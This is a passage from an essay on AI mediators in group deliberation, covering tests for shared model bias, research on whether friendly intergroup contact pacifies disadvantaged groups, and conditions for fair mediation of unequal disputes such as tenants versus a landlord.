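Groups whose opinions shift in the same direction may have heard the same good reasons. If most people underestimate how many 16-year-olds vote where they are allowed to, and every mediator gives the correct figure, support for letting them vote should rise in every group. Keeping some groups misinformed would be a bad way to preserve their differences. Enríquez and colleagues attribute changes of opinion in human deliberation to reflection, prompted by hearing other views and having to justify one's own, rather than to pressure to conform.

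Human deliberation produces shared shifts as well. In the Dallas poll, support for giving every newborn child a bond fell sharply in both parties after everyone read the same briefing. Hundreds of people read the same text in a briefing pack, and trained facilitators follow the same instructions. If the pack contains a misleading figure, the error doesn't cancel out across groups, and neither does a model's bias.

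Organizers can show a briefing pack to advocates on both sides before participants read it. An AI mediator writes a new text for every group, so nobody can check it for bias in advance, and a bias that is obvious across 1,000 statements may be undetectable in any one of them. A briefing pack also usually serves one event, while a popular model could be used to mediate on every subject in many countries at once.

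The evidence so far is consistent with both good reasons and mediator bias moving opinions in the same direction. Separate groups that used the Habermas Machine shifted the same way on prisons and asylum, and the researchers' test for bias couldn't rule out a modest one. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiment, six models changed people's opinions in similar ways, and the changes tended to match those in deliberative polls. This suggests that good reasons played a part, but a bias shared by all six models could also have contributed.

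### A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers could have several hundred groups discuss the same questions, randomly assigning each group a human mediator or an AI model from one of several companies. All the mediators would follow the same procedure, and every participant would privately rate their position before and after. In additional groups, members would read each other's opinions without a mediator.

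| Which groups move the same way? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Groups with any mediator, human or AI | The same reasons or the same briefing persuaded them |
| Groups with any of the models, but not those with humans | The models share a tilt, or convey something that the humans leave out |
| Only groups with one particular model | That model has a tilt of its own |

Each human mediator should handle only one or two groups, because one person mediating for all of them would tilt them as uniformly as a model would. To separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the briefing, the researchers could write two briefing packs independently and randomly assign those as well. If the models differ from the humans, someone has to check the facts in their statements before calling the difference a bias, since the models may have drawn on better information.

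The test needs many groups. Suppose the change in a group's average position typically varies by 1 point on the 0-to-10 scale from one group to the next. With 50 groups for each mediator, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 0.6 points between two mediators. Detecting a difference of 0.2 points, which could still decide a close referendum, would take about 400 groups for each. The researchers should also use several questions, since a model may favor one side on one question but not on another.

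The same experiment could measure the loss of variety. Researchers would list every distinct argument in people's opening paragraphs, then count how many appear in at least one final statement for each kind of mediator. Suppose people raise 40 arguments about letting 16-year-olds vote, and 30 of them appear across the human mediators' statements but only 12 across one model's. That model has narrowed the debate, even if nobody changed their mind. Counting arguments instead of comparing wording would also reveal statements that win approval by being vague, because they would contain hardly any arguments.

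## Who gains when conflict is lowered?

Joan and Iris have one vote each, and neither can evict the other. Many disputes are less equal. Suppose 20 tenants have complained about damp for a year, and their landlord brings in an AI mediator. The mediator hears from everyone and finds that they all want a healthy, well-kept building. All 21 endorse a statement that includes this goal and a promise of repairs "as soon as practicable". The tenants now like the landlord better, and several drop their plans to go to a tribunal, but the walls are still damp by spring.

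By any measure of agreement or hostility, this mediation succeeded. The argument against it runs as follows:

1. Where one side has more power, existing arrangements tend to favour that side.
2. The weaker side can often change them only by pressing its claims, for example through complaints, lawsuits or strikes.
3. People press their claims less when they feel friendly towards the other side and expect it to treat them fairly.
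4. So a mediator that lowers conflict and changes nothing else may help the stronger side keep its advantage.

The third step is the one psychologists have tested, mostly in research on intergroup contact, which means contact between members of different social groups.

### Ten course credits

*The Irony of Harmony* (Saguy, Tausch and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known experiment. *Social Harmony versus Social Change?* (Dovidio, 2010), a talk by one of the researchers, describes the design in more detail. Students formed two groups of three, and the researchers let one group decide how to divide ten course credits between the two groups. Before the division, the groups met and discussed either what they had in common or their differences.

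Members of the weaker group expected a fairer division after talking about common ground than after talking about differences. They also liked the other group more and paid less attention to the inequality. But the stronger group was no more generous after talking about common ground, and gave the weaker group less than a fair share in both cases.

One argument for mediation is that it can correct people's mistaken beliefs about each other. Here, a pleasant conversation seems to have produced a mistaken belief. But the study compared only two kinds of conversation, so talking about differences may have made people warier, rather than common ground making them more trusting. Students dividing credits also have much less at stake than tenants with damp bedrooms.

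In a second study, Saguy and colleagues surveyed Arab citizens of Israel. Those who had more positive contact with Jews tended to see Jews as fairer, and those who saw Jews as fairer tended to support social change less. Dovidio reports a similar pattern among Muslims in India.

The talk also presents ratings of different ways for groups to live together. White respondents rated blending into a single group 5.3 on average, while Black respondents rated it 3.3. Keeping separate identities within a shared one averaged 4.7 among White respondents and 6.1 among Black respondents. Opening a session with "we are all one community" may therefore adopt the stronger side's preferred description, though a designer may consider it neutral.

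### A weak link with several explanations

Researchers later surveyed 12,997 people in 69 countries about their contact with other groups and their support for greater equality. They used up to eight measures of contact and five of support, and calculated a correlation for every combination.

| Group | People | Average correlation between contact and support for change | Range across measures |
|---|---|---|---|
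| Ethnic majorities | 3,216 | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.46 |
| Heterosexual people who are not transgender | 4,898 | 0.23 | −0.11 to 0.43 |
| Ethnic minorities | 1,000 | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.21 |
| Sexual and gender minorities | 3,883 | −0.09 | −0.37 to 0.15 |

Contact is correlated with more support for change among advantaged groups and less among disadvantaged ones, which fits the worry. But the negative correlations are tiny. Squaring the correlations shows that contact accounts for less than 1% of the variation in support among either disadvantaged group, compared with 4 to 5% among the advantaged groups.

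The result also depends on what "support" means. In every group, people with more contact were generally more willing to work with the other group for justice. But in disadvantaged groups, people with more contact also tended to be less willing to join protests or talk about injustice among themselves. A movement could therefore gain allies while losing some of its support among disadvantaged people.

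In *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact*, Reimer and Sengupta (2022) combined 98 studies with a total of 213,085 participants from disadvantaged groups. On average, intergroup contact correlated negatively with seeing injustice (−0.07), collective action such as protests and petitions (−0.06), and support for policies to reduce inequality (−0.07). They estimate that 25 to 36% of studies, depending on the outcome, would find a positive correlation. For seeing injustice, the negative correlation was stronger (−0.13) in studies of adults' direct, positive contact, which is the kind a mediator would try to create.

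Almost all these studies surveyed people only once, so they can't show what caused what. Campaigners may have less time for friendships with the other side, or less interest in them. Bad experiences may also explain much of the pattern, because people who have many pleasant encounters tend to have fewer insulting ones, and insults may be what moves people to act. When Reimer and Sengupta accounted for negative contact, positive contact no longer had a clear link with any of the three outcomes.

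This matters for AI assistants that soften messages. If the landlord writes that the tenants should stop whining and the AI changes this to "I understand your frustration", the tenants lose some evidence of how he sees them. They may also lose a reason to keep up their complaint. That is speculation, since none of these studies tested such an assistant, but it follows from the explanation that currently fits the data best.

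Studies that follow the same people over time give another reason for caution about contact research. Hodson and Meleady (2024), in *Replicating and extending Sengupta et al. (2023)*, found that changes in a person's contact did not predict later changes in their bias. They studied bias rather than willingness to press claims, but their result suggests that differences between people with more and less contact may partly reflect who has contact in the first place.

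Taken together, the evidence makes the third step plausible, especially for false expectations, but doesn't show that friendly contact usually pacifies people.

### Settling for less

Legal scholars worried about unequal bargaining long before language models existed. *Against Settlement* (Fiss, 1984) objects that supporters of out-of-court settlement imagine a dispute between two neighbours of roughly equal means. Many real cases pit an injured worker against a large corporation, or a member of a racial minority against a police department. The poorer side may lack the information needed to predict what a court would decide, may need compensation immediately, and may be unable to afford a trial.

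The cost of a trial can hurt people even if they settle. Suppose a tenant claims £3,000 from her landlord for damp and has a 60% chance of winning, so the claim is worth £1,800 on average. Going to the tribunal would cost her £500, mostly for a surveyor's report. She is better off accepting anything above £1,300, and a landlord who knows this can offer her £1,350.

The tribunal would also cost the landlord £500, so he would be better off paying anything below £2,300. The tenant could in theory hold out for most of that, but he can wait and she may have rent to pay. A developer who looks only at settlement rates would count settlements of £1,350 and £2,250 as equal successes.

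Fiss acknowledges that money also affects who wins in court, but points out that a judge can ask questions, call witnesses and invite outsiders to contribute. An AI mediator could do a little of this by telling both sides what tribunals usually award. That would help the tenant predict the result, but she would still need money for rent while she waited for it.

Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) criticizes compulsory mediation for divorcing parents in California. Mediators there discouraged anger and steered people away from past wrongs towards future plans, which Grillo thought especially harmful to women who had good reason to be angry. An AI instructed to keep a discussion "constructive" could easily do the same. The tenants' case is about the past, so if they may talk only about the future, they can't explain why the landlord owes them anything.

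In *Harmony Ideology* (1990), a study of a Zapotec village in Mexico, the anthropologist Laura Nader traces the villagers' emphasis on compromise partly to missionaries and colonial rule, but also finds that they used it to keep the state out of their affairs. Officials have less reason to intervene in a village that settles its own quarrels. Harmony can therefore protect a weak group from outsiders, though it may also hide inequality within the group.

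### Can language models handle unequal power?

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that results from experiments with AI-supported deliberation will carry over to real politics. The participants resemble a jury, calmly discussing questions that mostly don't affect them directly. Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any democratic method would look good under such favourable conditions. In real politics, people face pressure from organized groups, and decisions affect their money and rights.

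This criticism applies well to the Habermas Machine experiments, because nothing depended on the final statements, but much less to the Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders' dialogues, whose participants were living through a war.

Lazar and Manuali also worry that a summary may omit the few people who say that a proposal would seriously harm them. Suppose two of the 20 tenants have children with asthma. The wording "as soon as practicable" may satisfy the other 18, and a summary that reports only what most tenants think will make that wording look reasonable.

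Their third objection is that people who lose need a reason to accept the result. Everyone can see how a majority vote works, but nobody can fully inspect how a language model arrived at a statement. This is less of a problem for the Habermas Machine, whose users vote on the statements. A majority vote isn't enough to protect a weak group, so Lazar and Manuali want constitutional limits on it. They are more hopeful about using language models in informal public debate, for example to help people find information and learn what others believe.

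Some political scientists think the bigger problem is that such systems consult people as isolated individuals. They argue that democracy depends on organized publics, meaning lasting groups such as unions, churches and movements where people work out shared interests and gain the power to act on them. ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota, includes Islamic centres, churches, rural groups and hundreds of childcare centres. When the US Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved. Their leaders had been meeting regularly for years, and after difficult discussions they kept the coalition together. The next year, the coalition helped pass a large package of social legislation in a state senate with a one-vote majority.

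A poll could have found that many Minnesotans wanted better childcare. It wouldn't have given them an organization that could bargain for it.

Organizing also changes what the tenants can get. Suppose £400 of each tenant's £500 cost is for the surveyor's report, and one report can cover the whole building. If all 20 tenants share it, each pays £20 for the report and £120 in total. The lowest offer worth accepting then rises from £1,300 to £1,680, even though nobody's legal case has improved.

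Tenants who talk to a mediator only in private may never discover this, so the mediator should also let them meet without the landlord. There they might use something like the Habermas Machine to decide what to demand, which the political scientists who emphasize organized publics see as a possible use for it.

### A minority of one

The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more than their proportional weight. Giving minority opinions extra weight doesn't necessarily protect people with less power, because a powerful person can also hold a minority opinion. The landlord is a minority of one among 21 people, so a mediator that gives minority opinions extra weight will move its statement towards his view.

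A less powerful group can also be a majority, as Black South Africans were under apartheid. Its members can disagree, with some tenants wanting repairs first and others wanting lower rent, so the group has no single opinion to protect. Generative social choice guarantees representation to groups that are large enough and want similar things, but it doesn't account for differences in power, such as a landlord's ability to evict tenants.

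The discussion of the voting age has the same problem. If the other four come to support letting 16-year-olds vote, Joan will be in the minority, and a rule that favours minority opinions will favour hers. But Joan can already vote, while 16-year-olds can't, and none of the five participants is 16.

To protect a weaker group, then, a mediator needs to know more than people's opinions. It also has to know who depends on whom for a job, a home or legal status, and who would lose most if the talks failed. It could ask, but people may be afraid to answer, and the stronger side may disagree about who is stronger. The organizers of the peacebuilders' dialogues judged for themselves which side was stronger when they asked the Israeli Jews to go first.

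### What the weaker side loses by fighting

The strongest reply is that open conflict often hurts the weaker side most. Tenants who withhold rent can lose their homes, and strikers lose wages long before a large employer runs out of money. Fiss's argument depends on the same fact, since the tenant accepts a poor offer because fighting would cost her too much. If a critic persuades her to reject £1,350 on principle, she, not the critic, has to pay for the surveyor.

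Friendlier relations can also help weaker groups directly. *Intergroup Contact is Reliably Associated with Reduced Prejudice* reports that contact between groups is linked to less prejudice even where people feel threatened or face discrimination. And since members of advantaged groups who have more contact with other groups also tend to support equality more, a movement that avoids contact could lose allies.

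Contact does not have to hide injustice either. Shum and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which a member of the advantaged group openly condemned the inequality during a friendly conversation. Contact then did not reduce people's willingness to act, and sometimes even increased it. Reimer and Sengupta cite related survey evidence that contact is associated with more support for change when disadvantaged people feel that the other side listens to them and sees them as competent.

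Saguy and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their research. *The Irony of Harmony*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their paper, reports that they recommend conversations about both common ground and unjust inequalities. Their recommendation is close to Mouffe's hope that enemies can become adversaries.

An AI mediator could encourage the landlord to admit that a year of damp was unacceptable, but it shouldn't write the admission for him to send. If he doesn't mean it, the tenants may end up like the students who expected a fair share of the credits.

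### When lowering conflict is defensible

Nobody needs special safeguards for a quarrel between equals. Where power is unequal, the evidence and arguments above suggest four conditions:

1. *The weaker side keeps its alternatives.* The tenants can still go to the tribunal, and time spent in mediation doesn't count against their deadline. Otherwise, the landlord gains by keeping them talking.
2. *People can discuss the inequality and the past.* The mediator may ask them to stop insulting each other, but not to stop saying who harmed whom.
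3. *The stronger side makes a commitment that others can check.* "The landlord will treat the walls by 1 March or reduce the rent by 20%" gives the tenants something better than a friendly impression. They shouldn't withdraw their claims before he has done it.
4. *The weaker side can organize and approve the result.* Its members can meet alone, get advice and vote on any agreement made in their name. Fiss warns that a union president, for instance, may settle to stay in power, so a representative's signature isn't always enough.

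The conditions apply mainly to agreements that require people to give something up. A mediator can help the tenants and the landlord be civil without meeting all four, provided the tenants remain free to press their claims. Emergencies are another exception. A ceasefire can save lives before anyone has agreed on who was wronged, and delaying it until then would be cruel. But the third condition still matters afterwards, because a ceasefire that leaves every grievance in place may not last.

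### What a trial should measure

A trial of a mediator for unequal disputes should measure more than agreement. It should also measure whether people are still willing to press their claims. Researchers could randomly assign rental buildings to a mediator that looks only for common ground, a mediator that also discusses the inequality, or no mediator. Three months later, they could offer every tenant a free appointment with a housing adviser and count how many accept. That would be better evidence than asking tenants whether they "support change".

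A fall in claims isn't necessarily bad, because it may mean that fewer flats are damp. The researchers should inspect the flats and compare only tenants whose walls are still damp. If fewer of these tenants seek advice after using the common-ground mediator, it may have calmed them without solving their problem. The researchers should also ask tenants at the end of the session what they expect the landlord to do, then compare their answers with what he does.

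Such effects may be hard to detect. A correlation of −0.07 corresponds to a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations between two equal groups. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference that small takes about 800 people in each group, and more if the researchers assign whole buildings rather than individuals.

The other measure is how much each side conceded. Independent experts who don't know how a case ended could estimate what each claim was worth before the mediation. Their estimates would be a better baseline than opening demands, since a landlord who begins with an absurd offer will seem to concede a great deal. If the tenant's claim was worth £1,800 and she settled for £1,350, she conceded £450. Some of that may be a fair price for avoiding the tribunal. But if tenants give up £450 on average across a thousand cases and landlords give up nothing, the mediator is helping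 landlords pay less than they owe, even if everyone says they are satisfied.
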